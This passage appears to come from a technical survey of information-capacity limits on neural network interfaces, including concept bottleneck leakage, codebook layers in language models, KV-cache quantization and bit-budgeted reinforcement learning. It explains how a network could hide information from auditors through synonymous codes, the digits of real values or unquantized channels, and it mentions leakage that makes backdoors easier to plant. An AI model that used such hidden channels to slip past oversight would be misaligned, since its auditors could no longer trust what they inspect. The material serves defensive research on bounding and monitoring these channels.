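In practice, Galliamov and colleagues compute the entropy by summing the logarithms of the noise levels, so this loss rewards the network for adding noise. But the entropy term doesn't discourage a stronger signal, and a network that doubles both its signal and its noise sends as much information as before. Oddly, raising β weakens both the reward for noise and the pressure to get the concepts right.

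Neither version bounds the capacity of the interface, because the encoder learns its own noise levels, as in VIB, and nothing restricts the size of the means. The penalties also don't reliably reduce the measured information. When Galliamov and colleagues applied them to the jointly trained model on CUB, the estimated information about the image increased. They suggest that their model kept useful features that the original had discarded. This may well help accuracy, but a designer couldn't use such a penalty to limit the interface to a chosen number of bits. Varying β from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the accuracy on CUB only between 72.2% and 72.9%.

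The results probably differ from those of Almudévar and colleagues more because of the tests than because of the idea of a penalty. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that the usual list of 112 concepts for CUB is complete, since standard preprocessing gives each species its own fixed concept profile. A model with this list can therefore identify the species without leakage. Almudévar and colleagues kept only 12 of CUB's 27 attribute groups and deliberately left out a fact that the MPI3D task required. When the concepts are incomplete, a penalty that prevents leakage has to lower accuracy.

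Galliamov and colleagues also started from a model with room to improve, because they trained for 100 passes through the data instead of the original recipe's 1,000. With the longer training, the model reached 79.5% accuracy without a penalty and 81.0% with one, so the extra training helped far more than the penalty did. A mild penalty may simply act as a regularizer, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The weak penalty in the table above likewise came with slightly higher accuracy on CUB.

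Their evidence that leakage fell is weaker than it looks. On CUB, their main leakage measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, dropped from 4.69 to about 2 for the jointly trained model. It is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others. Parisini and colleagues found that it varies a lot between repeated measurements of the same model, and that it is well above zero even for models that pass on only yes-or-no values and whose concept predictor is never trained on the task. It also captures little of the information that concerns the class rather than the other concepts.

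### Passing on only yes or no

A simpler option is to round each concept score to yes or no, as hard concept bottleneck models do. Each concept then carries at most 1 bit, without noise to maintain or a penalty to tune.

Almudévar and colleagues included two models of this type in their comparison. One predicts the concepts in sequence, so that later predictions can depend on earlier ones, and the other models the correlations between concepts directly. Both were about as accurate as the minimal model under its strict penalty.

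| Dataset | Strict penalty | Yes-or-no values, predicted in sequence | Yes-or-no values, modelled jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 24.9% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 30.1% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 68.9% | 62.3% |
| CUB | 73.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 88.7% | 89.9% | 91.8% |

Except on CIFAR-10, a hard limit reduced performance about as much as the strictest soft limit, or less. The leakage scores for these two models were as high as for ordinary models, at 28.2% and 24.3% on MPI3D. But Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage before the rounding, so the scores describe values that the class predictor never receives. They are relevant to interpreting the encoder's internal values, but not to limiting what passes through the interface.

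Researchers disagree about whether hard models leak. Parisini and colleagues hold that the design of these models rules out leakage. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues in which yes-or-no concepts also leaked, but less than real-valued ones.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Parisini and colleagues reserve the word "hard" for models whose two parts train separately, with rounding in between. Training then doesn't reward the concept predictor for encoding anything about the class, and the class predictor learns only from true labels. But errors in the rounded values can still carry information. If a predictor outputs "yes" to "black wing" for every dark bird, a yes is also evidence about the rest of the plumage. Under joint training, a network could learn to make useful errors of this kind, as in the species code that uses eight rounded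 concepts.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because the best model without leakage may be too inaccurate to use. To test this, the paper cuts the concept list for CUB from 112 to 22. A standard model with independent training, which leaks very little, then identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabeled values, which the network could use for anything, identified 73.3%.

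The usual objection to leakage is that it makes corrections unreliable, because overwriting a score also destroys any hidden information that the class predictor was using. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that this can happen. With only 22 concepts, several leaky models hardly improved, or got worse, when people corrected their concepts. Other leaky models responded well to corrections, which suggests that the problem is how a model leaks rather than leakage itself.

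The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Split the interface into the values that a correction overwrites and a remainder, R. The first condition, called sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

which means that the remainder contains everything the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts. The other, called localization, requires the information about each concept to sit in the part that a correction overwrites. A person can then change a concept without damaging the rest, and the class predictor still has all the other information it needs.

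To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training loss the class error that remains after replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones. If corrections are already localized and the class predictor is flexible enough, minimizing this term provably maximizes I(Y; R | C). Localization is harder to enforce directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it arises anyway, because the simplest solution for a network that constantly receives true concept values in certain places is to read them there.

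In experiments with the added term, the hybrid model and others that had ignored corrections became more accurate as people corrected more concepts. The effect also appeared in an ordinary network with no concept training. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 of its neurons and overwrote them with true concept values during part of its training. The network learned to use these values, and the neurons came to predict the matching concepts with a score of 81%, where guessing would score 50%.

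By common measures, the hybrid model also looked as interpretable as the standard one. It scored 93.7% on concept prediction, against 93.9% for the standard model on the same scale. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five interface values with the largest weights in each model's class predictor. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models. Two standard models that differed only in their random starting weights shared 4.5, and a hybrid model trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the standard one.

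The paper therefore questions the choice of the less accurate model. When the concept list is incomplete, a strict model can't fully explain the right answer either. A model that explains its answer partly through known concepts and accepts corrections is still useful, as is a doctor who gives a partial explanation.

### When a label has to mean what it says

Parisini and colleagues had argued the opposite a year earlier. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the network finds hints of this in the image and encodes them in the score for tumour grade, the doctor can't check the basis for the recommendation. Correcting the grade would also change the treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade. They argue that when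 the concepts can't support an accurate prediction and no more are available, the task isn't suited to a concept-based model.

The hybrid model avoids part of this problem because it doesn't present its unlabelled values as named concepts, and correcting a concept doesn't change them. But the doctor still wouldn't know what they contain. Comparing the largest weights doesn't show how much these values affect the answer, because 500 smaller contributions can add up. In the bird experiment, the hybrid model was 26 percentage points more accurate than the standard one, so information outside the named concepts evidently affected many of its answers.

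Parisini and colleagues also give a reason to doubt successful corrections as evidence. They studied concept embedding models, which have two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the vector that matches the true value. Training often includes such corrections, and the model can learn to put more information about the class into whichever vector is correct for the image. Correcting "black wing" then improves the prediction partly because the selected vector contains more information about the species, rather than because the wing is black. They found this effect on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others. It can't occur in the same way in the hybrid model, where a correction only sets a named value to zero or one.

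The objections that Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside are the most important ones for someone worried about a mesa-optimizer. The paper accepts that leaked information can fail under unfamiliar conditions and help a network exploit accidental patterns, but treats such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. Parisini and colleagues mention work by Lai and colleagues in which leakage made it easier to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's output. Benign leakage is defined by averages over data, so leakage that meets the definition could still be harmful on a rare input. The training term that encourages benign leakage also works against a capacity limit, because it rewards the network for sending as much useful information as possible outside the named concepts. In the hybrid model, 500 noiseless real values can carry an unlimited amount of information.

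A compromise may need less leakage than that. Parisini and colleagues trained a class predictor on the true values of 22 CUB concepts, and it identified 83.6% of the birds. Much of the standard model's shortfall, at 47.6% accuracy, may therefore come from misreading the concepts or from its simpler class predictor, rather than from missing concepts. Almudévar and colleagues suggest keeping the named values strict and adding a separate value for whatever else the task needs. Parisini and colleagues warn that a network may rely on such a channel instead of its concepts. A hard limit on the extra channel would address that risk. Two bits per image would be enough to distinguish four species that share the same concepts, but not to identify one of 200 species without using the concepts.

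## Vector-quantized layers inside a language model

A concept bottleneck model requires a list of named concepts, and nobody has such a list for the inside of a language model. A vector-quantized layer instead learns a codebook during training, which is a finite list of vectors called codes. The layer compares a whole vector with these codes and passes on only the ones that match best.

### From a vector to a few codes

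In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added vector-quantized layers throughout existing language models and then trained the models further. Each layer compares the incoming activation vector with every code using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. The layer then replaces the activation vector with the sum of the k most similar codes.

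Suppose the codebook contains four codes, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and k is 2. The vector (3, 2) is most similar to the first two codes, so the layer outputs their sum, (1, 1). It gives the same output for (3.00314, 2) and for (300, 200), so it doesn't pass on a message hidden in the last digits or in the length of the vector.

Like the random draws in VIB, the choice of codes causes a problem for training. A small change in the incoming vector usually leaves the choice the same, so it has no effect on the loss and the earlier layers learn nothing. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. It computes

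output = a + sg(q(a) − a),

where a is the incoming vector, q(a) is the sum of the chosen codes, and sg tells the training procedure to treat what is in the brackets as a constant. The two a's cancel, so the next layer receives exactly q(a). But when training traces the effect of a change in a, it acts as if the layer had passed a on unchanged. This approximation affects only how the weights learn, so the limit on what passes holds during training as well as afterward.

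Tamkin and colleagues also update the chosen codes at each training step and add a loss term that keeps them close to the vectors they replace. Cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length, so without this term the codes can keep growing and training becomes unstable.

The capacity follows from counting the possible outputs. A codebook of C codes has "C choose k" different sets of k codes, and the order within a set doesn't affect the sum. The layer can therefore pass at most

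log₂ (C choose k) = log₂ [C! / (k! (C − k)!)]

bits per use. With 10,000 codes, picking one takes 13.3 bits. Picking eight in order would take 106.3 bits, but the order is worth log₂ 8!, or 15.3 bits, and the sum discards it, which leaves 91. The table gives the limits that Tamkin and colleagues calculated, rounded up to whole bits.

| What the layer passes on | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10,000 codes | 14 |
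| 8 of 10,000 codes | 91 |
| 100 of 10,000 codes | 804 |
| 1,024 values with 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 values with 16 bits each | 16,384 |

These are hard limits, because no setting of the weights or the codes can produce more outputs than there are sets. The true capacity may be lower. In the example with four codes, there are six possible pairs, but (1, 0) and (−1, 0) can never be the two best matches because they point in opposite directions, and the same is true of (0, 1) and (0, −1). That leaves four pairs, so the layer's capacity is 2 bits, below the formula's limit of 2.58.

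Even a single code can carry hidden information. A network with 10,000 codes could assign 200 synonymous codes to each of 50 meanings, and use the choice of synonym to encode one of the 200 bird species. An auditor who labelled every code by its meaning would find nothing wrong.

### The cost in a model with 410 million weights

The largest model that Tamkin and colleagues modified had 410 million weights and 24 layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block (or MLP), which processes each token position separately. They tried codebooks in either the attention heads or the feedforward block, trained the models on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly. The last column gives the limit per layer and token position, assuming every codebook has the paper's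 default of 10,000 codes.

| Model | Accuracy | Bits per layer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights, no codebooks | 50.5% | no codebook limit |
| Every attention head, k = 64 | 48.4% | 8,880 |
| Every attention head, k = 8 | 46.7% | 1,456 |
| Feedforward blocks in 16 chunks, k = 64 for each | 48.5% | 8,880 |
| Feedforward blocks whole, k = 100 | 42.5% | 804 |
| 160 million weights, no codebooks | 46.8% | no codebook limit |

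Eight codes per head allow 91 bits for the head's 64 output values, or 1.4 bits per value. With this limit, the model did about as well as one with less than half as many weights. Using 64 codes recovered nearly half of the lost performance, but that limit is quite loose. It allows 555 bits, more than twice the 256 bits the values take up when rounded to 4 bits each.

The feedforward blocks were harder to quantize. With a single codebook per block, accuracy fell by eight points, and raising k helped less and less. Accuracy recovered when Tamkin and colleagues cut each vector into 16 chunks with separate codebooks, but this also raised the capacity limit elevenfold. In a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories, the codebooks had little effect on accuracy, which was 59.3% without them, 57.9% with eight codes per head and 59.5% with 100 codes in the feedforward block.

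The rest of the network has to adapt to the codebooks. When Tamkin and colleagues kept the 410-million-weight model fixed and trained only the codes, accuracy was 31%. Comparing every vector with thousands of codes also takes time, and the codebook version of this model generated text 69% more slowly than the original, or 52% more slowly with a fast search method. A 70-million-weight model was 35% slower with the fast search.

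Tamkin and colleagues also tested what the codes can represent in a smaller experiment. They generated number sequences from a machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to ten others, and trained a small language model to continue them one digit at a time. Without codebooks, 96.8% of the model's transitions were valid. Using one code per attention head barely changed this (96.4%). Using one code in every head and every feedforward block reduced it to 63.7%, and it took 128 codes in each to bring it back to 95.8%.

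A single code can carry 13.3 bits, which is more than the model needs to continue a sequence correctly. It needs at most the last three digits, which have 1,000 combinations and take about 10 bits. The drop therefore probably occurred because the network had trouble learning to work with such coarse quantization.

In the version with one code everywhere, many codes each represented a single state of the machine. When such a code was active, the model was in the matching state 97.1% of the time. For the best individual neurons, the figure was 70.5%, partly because each block had only 128 neurons to represent several hundred combinations of state and digit. Replacing the codes in the feedforward blocks with those of another state made the model continue almost exactly as if it were in that state.

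In the Wikipedia model, switching on the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. But Tamkin and colleagues could not interpret many of the codes in this larger model, so an interface can have a known capacity without being fully readable to people.

### Adding up the whole network

A limit of 91 bits applies to one attention head at one token position. The model has 24 × 16 = 384 heads, so together they can pass

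384 × 91 = 34,944

bits per position. This is about as much as 2,000 tokens of text could carry at the maximum of 17 bits each. With 64 codes per head, the total is about 213,000 bits. Every new token also allows the same amount again, so a text of 1,000 tokens allows about 35 million bits even with eight codes per head.

The codebooks also don't quantize the residual stream, the vector that the residual connections carry past each layer. Tamkin and colleagues kept it intact because deep networks are otherwise hard to train. An auditor who reads the codes in layer 10 therefore sees what that layer adds to the stream, not everything that later layers receive.

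Codebooks on all the attention heads can still limit how much the residual stream carries about earlier text. Information can then move between token positions only through codes, because the feedforward blocks and the residual stream stay within their own position. Since the network is deterministic, the vector at a position depends only on the token there and the codes its heads have output so far. After one layer, those codes can convey at most 1,456 bits about the earlier text. This limit grows by the same amount with each layer. After the twelfth, it exceeds the 16,384 bits that 1,024 values of 16 bits can hold, so from then on the number format gives the tighter guaranteed limit.

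To tightly limit the information passing from the lower half of the network to the upper half, a designer would have to quantize the residual stream itself at some layer. One codebook with k = 8 would allow 91 bits per position, or 91,000 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens. Tamkin and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. It would probably reduce accuracy more than quantizing the heads does, because everything the upper layers use would have to fit into eight codes per position.

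### Messages between modules

Counting is easier in a system with a few modules that exchange messages at known points. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, quantized only these messages and left each module's internal state alone. They divide a message into G segments and replace each segment with the nearest of L codes. All segments and all modules share one codebook. A message then carries at most

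G log₂ L

bits. In an example they give, 15 segments and 30 codes allow 74 bits. Adding segments raises the limit much faster than adding codes does. Doubling G doubles the capacity, whereas doubling L adds only one bit per segment.

Liu and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to answer questions about pictures of simple shapes. Splitting its internal messages into eight segments and quantizing each one raised accuracy from 76% to 88% on questions about two objects and from 57.3% to 62.7% on questions about three. Accuracy on questions about a single object, which require little communication, rose by only one percentage point. Using one segment or 16 helped less than using eight.

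They also tested graph neural networks, which represent objects as nodes and pass messages between them. The networks had to predict how objects would move in situations unlike their training data, such as scenes with two or three objects when training had always used five. Quantization improved these predictions. It also raised the movement prediction scores in all eight Atari games they tried. Based on the paper's p-values, the gain was statistically significant at the 5% level in five of them. The largest relative gain was in Pong, where the score rose from 0.14 to 0.30.

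One explanation is that a network with fewer possible messages is less likely to meet one it has never learned to interpret. Liu and colleagues prove a related theorem about the gap between a network's average score on n examples and its expected score, taken separately for each possible message. With quantization, the gap is at most proportional to

√[(G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n],

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. G ln L is the capacity of the interface in nats, so a lower capacity gives a tighter bound. But the theorem covers only new examples of the same kind as the old ones, whereas most of these tests changed the kind of example. Liu and colleagues also caution that their method helps only if the task depends on communication between specialized parts, and that too few codes can leave a network unable to express what it needs.

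Whether the limit is hard depends on where quantization happens. In the graph networks, each node receives the quantized sum of its incoming messages, so it gets at most G log₂ L bits from other nodes at each step. In the transformer, Liu and colleagues quantized only the last two layers, so the earlier layers exchanged real-valued information without this limit.

A translation model offers a more natural place for a codebook, between the encoder, which processes the source sentence, and the decoder, which generates the translation. The decoder receives information about the source only through the encoder's output. Liu and Niehues (2022), in *Learning an Artificial Language for Knowledge-Sharing in Multilingual Translation*, put a codebook there. With 10,000 entries and 16 segments, it would allow 213 bits per source token. But to protect translation quality, they passed the unquantized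 vectors to the decoder during part of training and always after training, so the codebook does not limit the finished system.

The model trained with a codebook had an average translation score of 21.9 when Indonesian was the language linking the others, compared with 21.7 for the same model trained without one. When English was the linking language, the scores were 20.9 with the codebook and 16.5 without it, although two other methods scored over 22. The codebook evidently helped the model learn, but these scores don't measure how well it would translate if limited to 213 bits per token.

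### Unused codes

Large codebooks often end up with many codes that the network never uses, a problem known as codebook collapse. In the model of the 100-state machine, the first feedforward block used 11 of its 10,000 codes in a test of about 1.3 million tokens. The most codes used in any codebook was 3,071.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, attribute representation collapse to training that updates only the codes a network selects. A code that starts far from the network's vectors is never selected, so it never moves closer. To fix this, they pass the whole codebook through a shared layer of trainable weights, so that updating one code also moves the others. *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved and proposes training a second small network to spread the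 codes evenly over the vectors they have to represent.

Unused codes still count toward the layer's capacity. The 11 codes in use carry at most 3.5 bits, but the layer can still pass 13.3 bits, and a network could reserve one of the other 9,989 codes for a rare input. A designer could delete the unused codes after training, which would lower the hard limit to 3.5 bits without affecting the test results. Deleting them earlier might make the model less accurate, as Tamkin and colleagues found with models that started with fewer codes. The designer could also keep the unused codes and raise an alarm whenever one appears.

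Finite scalar quantization avoids the problem by doing without a learned codebook. In this method, which Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, the encoder outputs only a few values, usually fewer than ten. The layer squeezes each value into a fixed range with a function such as tanh and rounds it to one of a small number of levels. If the i-th value has Lᵢ levels, the capacity is

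log₂ L₁ + log₂ L₂ + … + log₂ L_d

bits. Three values with 8, 6 and 5 levels have 240 combinations, or 7.9 bits, just enough to name one of the 200 bird species. Training again uses the straight-through estimator, but the levels themselves never move.

Mentzer and colleagues compared learned codebooks with finite scalar quantization in an image generator. The learned codebook used 81% of its 1,024 codes and gave an FID of 4.51. Finite scalar quantization used all of its 1,000 combinations and gave an almost identical FID of 4.53. In a test with smaller images, learned codebooks got worse beyond about 1,000 codes, while finite scalar quantization kept improving. Across all their tasks, switching to finite scalar quantization worsened the main measures by between 0.5% and 3%.

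These were all vision tasks. The method suits a designer who wants to set a small limit, because a network tends to use nearly all the capacity it has. The designer can then set the limit close to what the task needs, with few spare messages.

### Codebooks in larger models

Most recent work on codebooks in large language models aims to save memory by compressing the KV cache, which stores the key and value vectors that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Llama-3-8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token. If every number passes through a codebook before any later token reads it, the cache becomes an interface with a hard limit on how much information each token can send, whereas codebooks on the attention heads limit how much each token can receive.

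*GSRQ* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) quantizes these vectors in stages. It finds the nearest code, subtracts it, quantizes the remainder with another codebook, and so on. With 256 codes per stage, each stage adds 8 bits, so 16 stages for a block of 128 numbers use 1 bit per number. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

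| Bits per number | Bits per token, at most | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,048,576 | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 2 | 131,072 | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| 1 | 65,536 | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| 0.75 | 49,152 | 46.5% | not reported |

Performance dropped much more on the maths problems than on the exam questions. One likely reason is that the maths problems take several written steps to solve, and each step depends on reading the earlier ones correctly.

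The accuracy lost to such tight limits has fallen quickly. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (Cheong, Son and Yoo, 2026) tested several methods at about 1.25 bits per number. On six general benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.9% without quantization, 48.0% with a method from 2024 and 59.2% with the paper's own method. The new method groups numbers that tend to vary together, so that each codebook can use the pattern, and gives more precision to the numbers that affect attention most. On harder reasoning tests, a model with 14 billion weights lost 2.4 points, from 58.2% to 55.7%, while a smaller reasoning model lost 6.6.

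By comparison, Tamkin and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points out of 50.5 after it was retrained with 1.4 bits per number at its attention heads. The relative loss is close to that of Llama-3.1-8B, but the newer method fits its codebooks to a finished model without retraining it. The comparison is rough because the tests and the positions of the codebooks differ. The new limits are no tighter in total, since 1.25 bits per number still allows more than 80,000 bits per token.

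Cache codebooks often come with exceptions that undo the capacity limit. *VQKV* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 2.75 bits per number and kept the average score of Llama-3.1-8B on long-text tests almost unchanged, at 33.1 compared with 33.5. But it leaves the first four tokens and the latest 1,024 unquantized. A token can attend to the exact vectors of a token 1,000 positions earlier and copy information from them into its own vectors, which a later token can attend to in turn. Information could be relayed this way across a text of any length without passing through a codebook. The model also uses the original vectors while it processes the prompt. These exceptions don't matter for saving memory, but a designer who wanted a capacity limit would have to quantize every token from the start and accept any resulting loss of accuracy.

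*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to Codebook Features, but it drops the fixed size of the codes. In its 1.3-billion-weight model, the input to every feedforward block is a sum of a few vectors from a very long list. A formula generates each vector from its number in the list, which saves the memory that a learned codebook of this size would need. The model needed 20 billion training tokens to match a conventional model trained on 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that training took 8 to 14 times as much compute in total as training the conventional model.

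They write that the design leaves "no hidden channel" into the feedforward blocks, because everything a block receives appears in the list of active vectors. But the model multiplies each vector by a real number before adding it, and that number can carry extra information in its digits, just as the wing score could. An auditor would know which vectors were active but not how much information these numbers carried. Rounding each number to one of a few levels would put a hard limit on that information, but it would reduce accuracy by an amount nobody has yet measured.

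Other recent codebooks don't restrict the model. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, for example, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) fit a codebook to a finished model's internal vectors to help people interpret them, while the model still uses the exact vectors.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) takes a model that reasons in vectors instead of words and has it reason in codes from a learned codebook. It also trains a decoder to turn the codes back into the written steps they replace. If a separate model received only these codes, each code could carry at most log₂ C bits, where C is the number of codebook entries. A codebook of 10,000 entries would allow 13.3 bits per step, slightly less than an ordinary text token. The decoder's translation might leave out anything hidden in the choice between synonyms.

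## Reinforcement-learning policies that pay for each bit they read

An agent that controls a robot reads its sensors many times a second, but successive readings overlap. A camera image taken a tenth of a second after the last one shows very little new, so a receiver that can predict the image needs hardly any bits to learn its contents.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control* (RPC), used this overlap to train agents that use very few bits. RPC is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. RPC also penalizes the agent for taking in information about its surroundings.

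### A budget for a whole episode

RPC trains three networks together. At each step an encoder turns the observation s into a vector z of noisy values, as in VIB, and a policy chooses an action a from z alone. The third network is a predictor, which forecasts the next vector from the current vector and action. The training problem is to

maximize expected reward subject to I(all observations; all vectors) ≤ C,

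where C is a budget in bits for the whole episode. Later rewards and later bits count for less, as if the episode had a fixed chance of ending after every step. If that chance is 1%, an episode lasts 100 steps on average, and a budget of 30 bits allows 0.3 bits per observation.

VIB prices each vector by comparing it with a fixed reference distribution. RPC uses the predictor's forecast as the reference, so an observation costs, on average,

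log₂ φ(zₜ | sₜ) − log₂ m(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

bits, where φ is the encoder's probability density and m the predictor's. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the second term as a refund for whatever the agent could have predicted. Take a value with a mean of 0.995 and noise of typical size 0.1. Under VIB's usual reference it costs 3.32 bits. If the predictor forecasts the same mean and the same noise, it costs nothing, and if the forecast mean is off by 0.1, it costs 0.72 bits.

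The agent's reward at each step falls by λ times this cost, where λ is the price per bit. The agent can save bits by forecasting better, but also by acting in ways that make its forecasts come true. Training adjusts the price with the rule

log λ ← log λ + η (average cost − budget per observation),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Like the rule of Peng and colleagues, it raises the price when the agent overspends.

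The budget is a soft limit because it applies to an average over training. In the version that reads joint positions and speeds instead of images, z has 50 values, with means between −30 and 30 and noise of at least 0.1. The bound for signals of limited size then allows about 360 bits per observation, 1,200 times a target of 0.3. Even this looser limit requires the noise to stay at or above 0.1. The squashing function printed in the paper would let noise of 0.01 through unchanged, so a designer who wanted the limit would have to enforce the minimum separately.

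The penalty also leaves out what the forecast already contained. The vector can carry far more than 0.3 bits about the present situation, and RPC's policy, which has no memory, reads the whole vector at every step. To send only the new information through a real channel of about 0.3 bits, the designer would have to put a copy of the predictor behind the interface to fill in the rest.

### Returns at low bit rates

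Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with other ways of limiting information on six simulated tasks, two of which used images as input. The table shows the return (the total reward in an episode) for a two-legged walking robot at 0.3 bits per observation.

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 |
| VIB with a memory | 1,978 |
| VIB without a memory, two versions | about 530 |

The paper reports up to five times the return of a standard information bottleneck at the same bit rate, although its figures for the walker give a ratio of nearly seven.

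Limiting the bits changed how the agents behaved. In a driving simulator that rewarded speed and penalized crashes, agents with fewer bits overtook fewer cars. When overtaking was impossible, an agent limited to 0.1 bits per observation stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front. Agents used more bits within 15 metres of another car, so keeping their distance let them use fewer. The walking robot needed the most bits when a foot touched the ground, and it took longer steps under a tight bit limit.

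To test how well the agents managed without observations, Eysenbach and colleagues removed each observation with a given probability and let RPC use its forecast instead. None of the agents had trained with missing observations. All the methods did about equally well when nothing was missing, but when many observations were missing, RPC got more reward than the alternatives, including standard agents with a separately trained predictor.

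In another experiment, a robot arm learned to push an object to a target. A search program then chose a single starting vector, from which the policy and the predictor ran for 100 steps without any observations. The arm still completed the task. Using two such vectors in a row, it learned to push an object past a wall faster than an agent that started from scratch, though that agent eventually did better.

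A tight budget often lowers the reward, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) tested RPC again on six tasks, with 20 training runs for each. They compared it with a standard agent and with their own method, which penalizes actions that are hard to predict from the previous action and the situations before and after, but doesn't limit what the agent reads.

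| Task | Standard agent | RPC | Penalty on unpredictable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 683 | 568 | 920 |
| Walker Walk | 962 | 940 | 972 |
| Cheetah Run | 811 | 772 | 842 |
| Quadruped Walk | 738 | 842 | 918 |
| Humanoid Walk | 317 | 53 | 479 |
| H1 Walk (another humanoid) | 85 | 26 | 137 |

RPC did worse than the standard agent on five of the six tasks and failed almost completely on the humanoids. These scores come from You and colleagues' own version of RPC, and the original code scored even lower on four of the six. They attribute the poor results to the shortage of information. RPC was slightly more robust, however. When they made the robots' bodies 50% heavier, it kept 78.7% of its reward, compared with 73.2% for the standard agent.

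### Deciding whether to read at all

RPC reads every observation, even if it uses only a fraction of a bit from it. This is a drawback when obtaining the information is slow, for example when it comes from a planning program. Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, divided the input into two parts. The agent always receives the standard input, such as the squares of a maze directly ahead. A network uses only this input to set the probability d of reading the privileged input, such as the position of the goal. The agent receives the privileged input without noise with probability d, and otherwise receives random values.

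Goyal and colleagues call d the channel capacity, but it is a probability rather than a number of bits. If the privileged input holds b bits, each use of the channel passes at most d × b bits on average, as with the line that loses one message in four. If the input consists of exact real numbers, the capacity is unlimited and the KL divergence is infinite, so the finite information penalties in the paper depend on an approximation.

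In their experiments, agents that read less often performed no worse. After training in mazes with two small rooms, the agent reached the goal in 60% of mazes with twelve larger rooms, compared with 55% for a VIB agent that always read the goal's position. When the task was to find an object in a larger maze, the success rates were 52% and 22%. When the privileged input was the output of a planner, the agent did 72% of its reading near junctions, where it had to choose a direction. Six agents that had to coordinate their movements read one another's messages only 23% of the time and ended up slightly closer to their targets than agents that always read them.

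A design like this suits a hard limit on the number of readings. A program outside the network could allow, for example, ten per episode and block the rest. It could also log each reading, so an auditor could see when the agent requested information, but not how the agent used it.

A penalty can also remove the wrong bits. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller on demonstrations rather than rewards. Cutting the number of vectors per camera view from 256 to 48 raised its average success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from 83.2% to 97.0%. Adding a VIB penalty to the 48 vectors lowered the rate to 75.9%. Success fell most, from 95.8% to 33.0%, where the same scene allowed ten different tasks and only a written instruction told the robot which to do. Chen and colleagues found that the penalty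 had made the vectors much less sensitive to the instruction, so they no longer carried the details that each task required.

Their "hard budget" limits only the number of vectors, to 48. Each vector has 768 values, so at 16 bits per value the 48 vectors hold about 590,000 bits, roughly half as much as the uncompressed picture.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) sets separate limits on the information an agent keeps about its situation and about its actions. The agent starts with a coarse description of the task, and the algorithm refines it once the remaining learning error falls below the error caused by the coarseness. In small tasks whose situations fit in a table, this gave nearly optimal results under substantial compression. The descriptions come from finite lists, so the length of a list also sets a hard limit on this information. Nobody has yet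 shown that the approach works for a robot with a camera.

### Prediction behind the interface

At 0.3 bits per observation, most of the walking robot's knowledge of its own movement can't come from new observations, so RPC stores it in the predictor's weights, which don't count toward the budget. A tight limit on an interface thus favors putting more knowledge and computation into the module behind it, which is a drawback if the narrow interface was meant to keep that module simple.

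The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that agents with a predictor do much better when limited to few bits, and that these agents move towards situations they can predict. But RPC includes a predictor by design, so it doesn't show that a network would develop one by itself. The closest evidence is the VIB agent with a memory, whose return was nearly four times that of the versions without one. Its training didn't require it to forecast. It may have learned to anyway, but the returns alone don't show what the memory held.

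A predictor isn't a mesa-optimizer either, because it doesn't search through plans. But an agent that can predict the results of its actions has one of the main parts needed for planning. In the robot arm experiment, the researchers' program did the search by trying vectors and keeping those that earned the most reward. None of these studies tested whether limiting information makes a network more likely to learn such a search internally.

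### Short programs and narrow inputs

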